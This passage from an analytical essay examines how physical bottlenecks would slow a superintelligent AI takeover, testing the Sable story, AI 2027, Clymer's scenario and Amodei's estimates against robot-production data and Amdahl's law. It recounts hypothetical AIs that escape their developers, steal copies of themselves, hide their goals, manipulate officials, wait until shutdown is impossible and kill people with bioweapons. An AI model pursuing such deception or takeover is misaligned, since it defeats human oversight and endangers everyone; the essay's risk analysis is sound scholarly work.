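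One reader also doubted that diamond was the right test. Eric Drexler, who first championed this kind of nanotechnology, had deliberately chosen diamond as a difficult example and expected engineers to start with easier materials. The failure in Nottingham is therefore stronger evidence against a quick route to diamond machines than against molecular factories in general.

### Impossible or merely slow

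Critics of the scenario object that nobody could ever build such machines, and also that nobody could build them quickly. These objections are easy to confuse.

The blogger bhauth makes the first. "Grey goo" is an old name for tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, and bhauth considers it unlikely because each proposed improvement on living cells runs into trouble. Without water, the parts would stick together. Controlling chemical reactions takes flexible molecules like enzymes, which shake too much at ordinary temperatures for a rigid arm to place anything precisely. A machine with a diamond shell couldn't take the shell apart to reproduce. Solving all these problems would produce a living cell with some superfluous arms. In a follow-up, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth adds that diamond isn't better than flesh in every respect, since a large diamond crystal withstands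 impacts worse than some protein materials.

A reader replied that bhauth considers the changes one at a time, and that a design combining several might avoid the problems. Machines that reproduced more slowly than bacteria could also be useful if they made things bacteria can't. Neither side can settle this without a working design or a proof that none exists. Bhauth says that an AI might have other ways to take over.

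Titotal's main objection is about speed, as a long exchange in the essay's comments shows. One commenter thought the essay had missed the important question of whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. Titotal and the commenter then gave their estimates.

| Question | Commenter | Titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying factory made of diamondoid possible? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
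| Is something self-copying and more impressive than natural life possible in any material? | About 95% | Over 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build it within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

They agree that some such machine is possible, though titotal has no idea how impressive it could be. They disagree about how quickly the laboratory work could be done. Titotal argues that an AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret would either have to rely on people in laboratories, who work at human pace, or need an automated laboratory, which people would first have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Titotal doubts that anyone, even with a million superintelligences, could assemble experiments on the necessary scale within a year, because the buildings and equipment could easily take longer.

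The commenter replied that people who merely followed the AIs' instructions wouldn't have to work at their usual pace, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps two. But this estimate assumes that the AIs have "an obedient human nation of servants" and aren't working in secret, so it applies better to open construction than to the case titotal had in mind.

The commenter also suggested handling the uncertainty by giving each tenfold increase in research a chance of success. For example, there might be a 5% chance that ten times as much research as people have done would be enough, a 5% chance that the next tenfold increase would be if the first fails, and so on. With these numbers, ten thousand times as much research would have a 19% chance of succeeding, and it would take fourteen tenfold increases to pass 50%. A million fast minds could supply many tenfold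 increases in thinking, but nobody has shown that they could do the same for experiments. The commenter expected clever ideas to come easily to them, and thought the main constraint would be experimental data or computing power.

Another reader, on LessWrong, suggested imagining 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, who never die or forget anything and have a billion years to think, but can run no interesting experiments and have only limited computing power. The reader was sympathetic to Yudkowsky's argument, but put the team's chance of inventing nanotechnology at only about 40%, even with almost unlimited thinking and almost nothing else. The reader expected a superintelligence to do better.

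Yudkowsky said in the discussion of titotal's essay that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond. Titotal objected that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the ordinary strong bonds between atoms, so the new name doesn't distinguish the machines from existing life. Weak bonds can also be an advantage, since whatever assembles a structure has to release each piece after placing it.

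Other readers argued about how much depended on the example. One compared the argument to a warning that a saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boiler. If the boiler turns out to be safe, the saboteur may still sink the ship another way. A second answered that if the clearest example fails, people should be at least slightly less confident in the warning. A third thought that easy nanotechnology was essential specifically to the claim that everyone would die with no warning and no visible preparation. That seems right, because even if another route were just as deadly, there is no general reason to expect it to be as quick or as hard to notice.

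*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, answers the objection that tiny self-copying factories are impossible. It argues that algae are already solar-powered factories of this kind, and that evolution leaves many better designs unexplored because it can only make small changes that are useful straight away. It treats the time needed separately, saying that a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people and that experiments "probably would not be much hindrance". Algae are good evidence that small factories are possible, but they give less support to a one-week timetable. The page says they can double in less than a day, but at one doubling a day they would grow only 128-fold in a week.

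### Sable's three years

Yudkowsky wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called. Its middle part tells the story of an AI called Sable. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes this as a science-fiction story that the authors present as only an example. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide, the stages take roughly this long:

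| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sable thinks overnight on 200,000 GPUs and decides to escape | 16 hours | Thinking |
| Its developer trains it further and releases it to companies | Days | The developer's work |
| It steals a copy of itself and gathers money, helpers, robots and access to laboratories | Two months, then another three | Mostly people and purchases |
| It causes a pandemic, and robots gradually replace the dead | About two and a half years | Illness, medical treatment and construction |
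| It learns to improve itself and becomes superintelligent | No figure; begins three years after the escape | Thinking and computing |
| It develops molecular factories | About a week | Small, fast experiments |
| The factories multiply | Doubling perhaps every hour | Physical growth |

On the first night, Sable produces more than a trillion vectors, the lists of numbers in which it thinks. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version of the story, quotes a calculation of the subjective time this represents. If each vector is worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think that much.

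Most of Sable's 14,000 years of thinking in one night comes from running many processors rather than from fast thought. Each GPU produces 100 vectors a second, which is about 30 times the human rate of 200 words a minute, counting each vector as a word. If every step depended on the one before, Sable would get through about a month of human thinking that night. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the processors share memories and work more like one mind than a crowd, and that a vector may be worth much more than a word. Even so, the 14,000 years are a total across processors, and don't show that Sable could finish 14,000 years of dependent steps in a night.

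Faster thinking might also have shortened the three years before Sable becomes superintelligent, because they end when it makes a breakthrough in understanding its own mind. The robots and the pandemic keep Sable safe and give it more computers, but the story doesn't make clear whether Sable had to wait for them. Thinking may always have been on its critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date.

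Nanotechnology is still in Yudkowsky's takeover story, but it is less central than it was. The molecular factories still take about a week, and they now come at the end, after the pandemic has made people weak and dependent. In the 2008 and 2022 versions, the AI won by using nanotechnology, whereas Sable has nearly won before it starts building the factories.

The week has also become easier to believe. The AI of 2008 had an internet connection and had to wait for couriers, whereas Sable is already superintelligent and controls robots and much of the world's industry when its week begins. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts most of the slow work in the three years before, so the week makes up less than 1% of the story's timeline.

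In an earlier forum discussion, Yudkowsky had argued that the order of events matters. A pandemic alone couldn't replace nanotechnology in his argument, he wrote, because an AI needs its own industry before it can safely kill the people who keep its computers running. One participant suggested that the AI could keep some people alive by controlling their medicine, and have them run its hardware until it had built a replacement. Sable's plan is similar. The AI chooses whom to save, and robots take over as the workers die.

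*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't claim that events will follow this course. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. The story therefore doesn't show which route they consider most likely, only that their conclusion no longer depends on an AI going from an internet connection to nanotechnology in a week.

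### The shopping trip

In its website's answer to "Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?", If Anyone Builds It begins by conceding the main point, that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Even a 500-fold gain would require that waiting make up no more than about 0.1% of the work.

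The page compares this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, which makes the trip 2.5 times as fast. Even a much faster car could never make the trip more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains. This is an example of Amdahl's law, in which the ride represents thinking and the hour in the shop represents waiting.

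Once the shopper has a car, it makes more sense to shorten the hour in the shop than the drive. Doubling the car's speed would save six minutes, while halving the time in the shop would save thirty. The authors argue that a fast mind would likewise see the value of shortening its experiments. They call the constraint real but "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem", and list six ways around it.

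| What the AI might do | Effect on the waiting | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing data | A test disappears | The data contain the answer |
| Think of a quicker test that is just as reliable | A test gets shorter | Such a test exists |
| Run many quick but unreliable tests side by side | A test gets shorter | The tests don't all go wrong for the same reason |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | Several tests become one | The effects can be told apart |
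| Build equipment that tests faster | Later tests get shorter | Somebody first builds it at the old speed |
| Build something that works under any of its ten best guesses | Tests disappear | One of the guesses is right |

*Think Twice*, the 2013 reply to Kevin Kelly, had already made some of these points. The most important addition is the last one, which lets an AI skip a test without knowing what the result would have been. This works best when there are few open questions. An AI with ten separate questions, each with two possible answers, would have to prepare for 1,024 combinations, and it can't prepare for a possibility it hasn't thought of.

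Together, the methods could save a lot of time. If a plan contains two years of tests, and existing data make three quarters of them unnecessary, the rest take half as long, and running them in pairs halves the time again, the two years become about six and a half weeks. But if one of the two years is spent constructing a building, which none of the methods speeds up, the plan still takes a year and three weeks. The website's list is about experiments, and most of it doesn't apply to construction, deliveries or machinery that has to multiply.

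### Einstein, the genome and the space probe

The historical examples in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies support the claim that thought can replace experiments, but they don't show by how much. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take 15 years, and the book says that researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows how quickly work can go once the right tools exist, but getting to that point took about eleven years, and the project finished only two years early. An AI might have thought of the better methods on the first day, but someone would still have had to build and test the machines.

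Engineers who design space probes plan carefully, because they can't keep launching new ones to see what goes wrong. They also fit probes with general-purpose instruments, so that they can try new ideas without another launch. So people replace tests with thought when tests are expensive. But these engineers can rely on well-understood physics and many earlier flights, while an AI inventing a new kind of molecular machine would have less existing knowledge to rely on.

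The authors' best example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They say that nobody tested the theory on new data for eight years, until the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight-year figure is misleading because it fits only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. If anything, the correction helps the authors' case, because Einstein fixed his mistake without waiting for an eclipse. But the evidence he needed already existed, because astronomers had been recording the positions of the planets for centuries.

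*If Anyone Builds It* adds that people could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites, if they already had space flight. That estimate excludes the decades people spent learning to launch satellites.

Simulation raises the same issue. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that AI systems can learn to control robots partly or entirely in simulation, which works because programmers know the rules that govern a robot's movements well enough to write a good simulator. Titotal says that high-quality simulations in quantum chemistry, which deals with how atoms bond, can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer and are still approximations. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mocks critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, since AlphaFold largely did. His point is fair, but AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein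 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and nobody has a comparable collection for machines that don't exist yet.

Another part of Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how far intelligence can replace trial and error. *AGI Ruin* says that people could probably learn to make a superintelligence safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but Yudkowsky expects them to fail because they must succeed on the first critical try. Yet he assumes that the AI could invent a new industry with few failures. These claims are consistent if the AI is much more intelligent than people, but the speed of a takeover then depends on how many failures greater intelligence could avoid, and the book's examples can't establish that number.

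The blog Bayesian Investor cites one outside estimate, from a market on the forecasting site Manifold, which suggested that a molecular assembler would arrive about a year after superintelligence. Bets about an invention nobody has made are weak evidence, but the estimate is about fifty times as long as Sable's week.

### The remainder test

Here the remainder is the time from when an AI can design the machinery it needs to when it no longer needs people to keep its computers running. Sable becomes superintelligent late, so its remainder covers only the last stages.

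| Conclusion | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI could eventually manage without people | Holds | Holds | Holds, if nobody stops it |
| Everyone could die at the same moment | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| People would have no warning | Probably holds | Holds if the work attracts no attention | Fails, unless people misunderstand what they see |
| A safe AI could carry out a pivotal act before rivals catch up | Holds | Holds with a six-month lead | Fails on the figures in *AGI Ruin*, unless it can delay them |
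| Developers get only one try with a dangerous AI | Probably holds | Depends on whether they can still shut it down | Depends on whether they can still shut it down |
| Sable's story ends in extinction | Holds | Holds | Holds, if no rival AI interferes |

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend the first and last conclusions. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that locking down the internet and the laboratories that make DNA wouldn't change the outcome "in the long run", because a superintelligence would find another way. It suggests, for example, that the superintelligence could buy robots to build a secret laboratory. That may well be possible, but it would probably take longer than sending an order to an existing laboratory, which would give people more time to notice.

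A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A slower takeover is less certain to succeed because more has to go right. During Sable's three years, the developer's alarms fail on the first night, nobody discovers the stolen copy in time to stop it, and Sable has to sabotage rival companies without anyone tracing the damage. It can't reach some military laboratories because their computers aren't connected to the internet. Sable is also short of time, since SuperSummary reports that it starts looking for ways to weaken human control once it recognises the threat from rival AIs.

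## Scenarios that put dates on the physical steps

Yudkowsky and Soares give only rough lengths for the stages of Sable's story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives calendar dates for both the AI research and the factories and robots that follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn the forecast into a story.

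The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain sees signs that its best AI is working against it, but carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. By December 2027 it has a superintelligence, Agent-5, that secretly wants power. In mid-2030, Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### Thirty months from superintelligence to takeover

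In the scenario, AI first codes as well as the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence nine months later, in December. The takeover takes another thirty months.

| Period | What happens | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 to mid-2028 | Agent-5 redesigns its own mind and wins the trust of officials, and OpenBrain releases it to the public | Thinking, and people's decisions |
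| Mid-2028 to the end of 2028 | America and China set up special economic zones, which soon make a million robots a month | Building |
| 2029 | Both countries arm themselves, then agree to replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1 | Building, with negotiations alongside |
| January to mid-2030 | Factories and solar panels spread across the world, and Consensus-1 attacks | Building, and waiting by choice |

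Thinking could be the main activity only in the first period, which lasts six months. Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so it has about a century of subjective time in that period. If its thinking took no time, the takeover would come at most six months sooner, and probably less than that, because officials need some of those months to get used to relying on Agent-5.

Physical build-up goes on for 24 of the 30 months, or 80% of the interval. The AIs need at most about 18 months of build-up to win, or 60% of the interval, because by late 2029 everyone in the story knows that people would lose a fight.

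In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. The AI 2027 scenario is fast because the AI gets past the first kind before it has to deal with the second. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says he expects that most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today when AIs become superintelligent inside AI companies, and that "the real-world bottlenecks hit" only after that.

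### People build it and the AI waits

Karnofsky expected people to give AIs robots and weapons in the ordinary course of business, but in *AI 2027* they do so in a hurry. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs persuade Beijing that America is doing the same. Both governments waive their regulations inside the new zones. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI work there for very high pay. Agent-5 watches them through phones and augmented-reality glasses and tells them where to put each part.

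Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons and the stronger armed forces. It cares much more about succeeding than about being quick, because if it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually reach. Consensus-1 is just as cautious and delays its attack for longer than most people would think necessary.

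A plan like this requires people to keep deciding in the AI's favour, though it doesn't require an accelerable fraction close to one. After Agent-5 becomes superintelligent, people make at least six important decisions that favour it: they release it to the public, let it into the military, waive the rules in the zones, install Consensus-1, open more zones around the world, and let the factories into areas where people live. If each decision had an independent 90% chance of going the AI's way, all six would do so only 53% of the time.

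The decisions aren't really independent, because somebody who has taken a superintelligence's advice five times with good results will probably take it again. The story also requires less persuasion than it might seem to, since *AI 2027* describes Agent-5's methods as ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well.

The forecasters say December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of staying in control. Agent-5 runs no robot factories at that point, so people lose control through misplaced trust, perhaps as much as two years before they could no longer win a fight. The other ending also depends on a human decision. A committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead of 6–4 to continue, and people stay in charge.

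### Five times wartime speed

*AI 2027* bases its estimate for the robots on how fast American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. In the scenario, a million superintelligences manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. They first adapt existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories that make better robots. This continues until the new economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own raw materials.

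The fivefold gain is small compared with the other speed-ups in the scenario. In September 2027, AI makes progress on algorithms about 50 times as fast as people would alone, even though a shortage of computing power for experiments slows it down. If Agent-5's speed of thought were the only reason for the fivefold gain, Amdahl's law would put *a* at 0.80. The scenario requires a lower value, because some of the gain comes from better robot designs and clearer instructions. Finishing a ten-year plan in a week requires an *a* of at least 0.998.

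Kokotajlo explained the figure to 80,000 Hours. He argued that the best industrialists seem to build things much faster than good ones, which suggests that people are not near any inherent limit. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so perhaps five times as fast as people overall.

This shows that management matters, but its gains can run out. Suppose an ordinary manager converts a factory in 24 months and an exceptional one does it in 12 by avoiding mistakes and idle time. If 8 of those 12 months are spent waiting for machine tools, a perfect manager would still need 8 months, a threefold speedup over the ordinary one. Any further speedup has to come from the toolmakers. A superintelligence that also ran the toolmakers' factories might shorten that wait, but it would face the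 same problem with their suppliers.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked how much lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology would delay the robots. "Enormously," Kokotajlo replied. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He thinks the wartime comparison already allows for such delays, since wartime factories faced them too. But governments at war can override objections and redirect whole industries, so the comparison is fair only if governments treat the robot build-up as an emergency. Kokotajlo expects them to, because each country will fear the other's robots, and he thinks the profits would attract investors even without a rivalry.

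The forecasters also estimate how fast a robot economy could copy itself. Tesla's factory in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year, with a combined weight of around 1.5 million tons. The forecasters use the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building to estimate that the factory weighs about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than five months. From this they suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year.

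That is a very rough guide, because a car factory assembles parts that other factories make from materials supplied by mines and smelters. A robot economy would have to copy all of these. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay in AI Frontiers, handles this better. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and finds that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. In *AI 2027*, the zones would take about a year to double on their own, but they double faster at first because they can buy from the human economy.

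### A million robots a month

The best independent check on these numbers comes from Denain and Rivière (2026) at Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, they estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so a million a month would be 750 times that rate. The comparison isn't exact, since Kokotajlo also has mining machines, vehicles and factory robots in mind. The definition of "robot" matters a great deal, because the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

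Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027, almost exactly when Agent-5 becomes superintelligent. If people stay in charge throughout, they think the world could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The zones in the scenario reach 12 million robots a year two years earlier.

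These estimates don't contradict each other, because Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligent managers and largely set aside robots that build robots. Their data can still be used to test the fivefold speed-up. They assume that on current trends the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. The next table compresses five years of the wartime growth they found in six industries into one year.

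| Industry | Growth per year in wartime | Five years' growth | Humanoids a year, starting from 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65-fold | 2,200-fold | 430 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47-fold | 1,800-fold | 360 million |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 170-fold | 34 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91-fold | 25-fold | 5 million |
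| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.7-fold | 14-fold | 3 million |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.32-fold | 4-fold | 0.8 million |

The American examples from the Second World War all exceed the scenario's 12 million, and the others fall short. The scenario's figure is therefore consistent with speeding up the most impressive mobilisations fivefold, but not typical ones. The highest numbers in the table are not realistic forecasts, because the parts would run out long before those numbers were reached.

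Robot joints need precision gearboxes called reducers, which are already scarce. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and making 12 million a year would take 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a surge in demand, but over about three years. They also found that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China with unlimited money and usually more than two years in the West, while converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. The scenario allows about six months between the creation of the zones and a million robots a month. At normal speed, the first new factories would barely have opened by then, but at five times that speed, the eight months Tesla needed in Shanghai would shrink to seven weeks, leaving time for several rounds of building.

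One commenter in the forum discussion *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that growth would be even faster, with the world making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. That is more than 80 times the output in *AI 2027*. The commenter regarded five times wartime speed as a lower bound and something like Yudkowsky's nanotechnology as an upper bound.

Others in the discussion pointed to problems that a weight comparison misses. Robots have many more small moving parts than cars, and batteries for a billion robots a year might take ten times the world's current lithium production. One reader who had worked with industrial robots said that specialists often have to fly in to repair them. The same reader calculated that a car driven for as many hours as a robot works would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times the usual maintenance.

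The optimistic commenter answered that the first robots could be crude. They could plug into the wall and wear out after a year, as long as they could do factory and construction work. Such robots would be easier to produce, but more of the output would go to replacing worn-out ones. Doubling a fleet every year takes twice as many new robots if each lasts only a year as it does if they last indefinitely.

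### From a year to a few weeks

Opinions differ most about what happens after the first robot factories. The essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robot factories copy themselves about once a year, and finally nanotechnology takes over. The estimate for the second stage assumes current physical technology, and the input-output calculation seems to do the same.

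*A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, another online scenario, is much slower. In it, robot factories on Mars grow exponentially and are due to cover the planet by 2055. A commenter thought the scenario's author expected doubling times to stay near one year for decades, and objected that a superintelligence would invent far better machinery. The commenter estimated that a robot economy would be growing as fast as grass, which can double every few weeks, within "a year or two", but stressed how uncertain this was. Covering Mars from a single square mile takes about 26 doublings, which would take 26 years at one doubling a year and a year and a half at one every three weeks.

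Kokotajlo uses grass in the same way in his interview with 80,000 Hours, as proof that large objects can copy themselves quickly. But grass doesn't have to make computer chips or ball bearings. The comparison shows that no law of physics forbids such growth, but not how many years of experiments would separate the first robot factory from a machine that copies itself as quickly as grass. The race ending doesn't rely on the comparison. Economic growth there speeds up about 32-fold, which would shorten today's 20-year doubling time to about seven and a half months.

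In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AIs could run their own mines, factories and robots without human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. One issue they discuss is tacit knowledge, which workers pick up on the job and seldom write down.

Tacit knowledge would be a serious obstacle for an AI that killed everyone in its first week. It is less of an obstacle in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 is worse than some people at a few specialised skills for its first months but then has more than a year to watch millions of people work. If Lee is right, Consensus-1 would still destroy its own supply of workers, however long it waited.

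### Clymer's two years

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) is a scenario by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. It goes from the first AIs that can use a computer to the takeover in about the time that Agent-5 and Consensus-1 spend on factories. Clymer's AI, U3, automates research inside the company that made it, hides its real goals and secretly takes control of the company's systems. It then provokes a war between the major powers and releases biological weapons. U3 outgrows the surviving governments by using human collaborators and hidden industrial bases that it prepared beforehand.

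U3's research is quick because it happens mostly on computers, and the destruction is quick because the armies already exist and diseases spread by themselves. The industrial contest is shorter than in *AI 2027* because U3 has much less industry to outgrow. If its bases began with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity and doubled every year, they would need ten years to match the rest of the world. If war and disease had first destroyed 99% of everyone else's industry, the bases would need a little over three years, or about ten months if they doubled every three months.

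U3 therefore depends less on people's goodwill than Agent-5, which builds its factories openly and with permission, but it depends more on secrecy. U3's bases have to go unnoticed while the world's governments are still intact, and they have to keep working through a war with few outside supplies.

### The forecast so far

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the forecasters explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for such an AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They had also written that the AI progress described for 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 instead, the thirty months would start later.

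Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) that the scenario had correctly predicted the rise and rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. He co-wrote the scenario, and his judgement is informal. Accurate predictions about coding agents make the dates for AI research more credible, but they are hardly evidence about how fast a superintelligence could convert a car factory, because nobody has seen a superintelligence attempt it.

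### The remainder test

In this scenario, the remainder is the time from superintelligence to an economy that the AIs can run and defend without people. It is about two years in the race ending, so the last column closely matches the story as written.

| Conclusion | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence could end up in control of the world | Holds | Holds | Holds, if people keep cooperating |
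| The takeover comes by mid-2030 if superintelligence arrives in December 2027 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| People have no plausible chance of control after December 2027 | Probably holds | Holds if they trust the AI | Holds only if they trust it for two years |
| The Chinese AI, about three months behind, can't spoil the plan | Holds | Borderline | Holds only if the two AIs make a deal and keep it |

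If Agent-5 could convert factories no faster than people did in wartime, the 24 months of building would become ten years and the takeover would move to 2038. Agent-5 would probably accept the delay, since a few years matter little to it. But it would have to keep people's trust through three American presidential elections instead of one, and any AI that people built in the meantime would have to be friendly to it or weaker.

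## Explicit estimates of how far the physical world slows a fast mind

Unlike most takeover stories, *AI 2027* gives a figure for how much faster a superintelligence could build things. Other writers have estimated how much the physical world would slow a fast mind, but most were writing about science and the economy. Their figures don't transfer directly to a takeover plan, which may not require developing cures, finding customers or getting regulatory approval. But they give a rough idea of how much waiting ambitious technical work would still involve once thinking is fast and cheap.

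### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sketches what "powerful AI" could do for the world if everything goes well. Its author, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do from a computer. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this speed range on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

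Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. Extra intelligence does little for a project that is short of something else, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit what intelligence can achieve.

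| Limit | Amodei's example | In a takeover plan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Applies to every physical step |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories | Applies if the plan needs new science |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Applies to forecasting wars, markets and people |
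| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits | A hostile AI could ignore the rules, but it would have to avoid discovery |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Applies |

Biology and takeover differ most in the constraints humans impose. Amodei assumes an AI that respects laws and people's wishes, and leaves hostile AI to discussions of risk. A hostile AI could skip clinical trials, but people might try to stop it, and his estimate doesn't account for that.

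Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time. An AI might, for example, develop a test on cells in a dish to replace an experiment on live animals. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits.

He estimates that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. Some discoveries also come much later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it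 could be used to edit genes.

### The share this implies

If thinking 100 times faster were the only cause of a tenfold speedup, Amdahl's law would give 1/10 = (1 − *a*) + *a*/100, where *a* is the share of the original time spent thinking. That share would be about 0.91. A century of biology would then take ten years, with about nine years of waiting and 11 months of thinking. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 11 months.

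The result depends on which figures one takes from Amodei's ranges. Fitting 50 years into 10 is a fivefold gain and gives an *a* of 0.81, while fitting 100 years into 5 is a twentyfold gain and gives 0.96. If the AI thinks only ten times faster than people, a tenfold gain requires an *a* of exactly 1, which means no waiting at all and contradicts Amodei's list of limits. Something other than speed must therefore contribute to the gain, at least at the lower end of his range for thinking speed.

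The most obvious candidate for explaining Amodei's tenfold gain is the number of AI copies. Suppose a century of biology consists of 200 projects that each need five years of experiments, and people have enough laboratories to do ten at a time. The projects then take 20 rounds of five years, or 100 years. If AIs could equip and run enough laboratories for 100 projects at a time, two rounds would be enough, and the same work would take ten years. This produces the tenfold gain even though nobody thinks faster, no experiment is shorter, and the accelerable fraction of each project is zero.

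Amodei's estimate probably includes much of this, because he thinks many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. So 0.91 is closer to an upper limit for a tenfold gain at that speed, and the true share could be much lower.

Parallel work also explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Progress of 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both hundredfold gains, so they are equivalent under Amdahl's law. But in the example, AIs with enough laboratories could do 2,000 projects at once and finish them all in five years, while no number of laboratories would let them finish even one project in a year. Amodei calls this an unavoidable constant delay. Experiments and new hardware take a certain time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

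So Amodei is estimating a minimum number of years, and a takeover plan that needs one new technology would face the delay of one project rather than of a whole century of progress. His examples of single products are much quicker. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough. He expects a drug that works very well to take roughly a year. These times include human trials, which an AI indifferent to safety could skip, but they also rely on methods that scientists had developed over decades. A plan based on existing biotechnology might therefore still take months however fast the AI thinks, while one that needed a new branch of biotechnology could take years.

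The speeds Amodei gives in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his essay on the risks of AI, hardly change the calculation. The essay repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed and the caveat that the physical world's response time may limit the AI, but it also refers to AI systems that operate "hundreds of times faster" than people. If *s* is 300 instead of 100 and the gain is still tenfold, *a* falls from 0.91 to 0.90.

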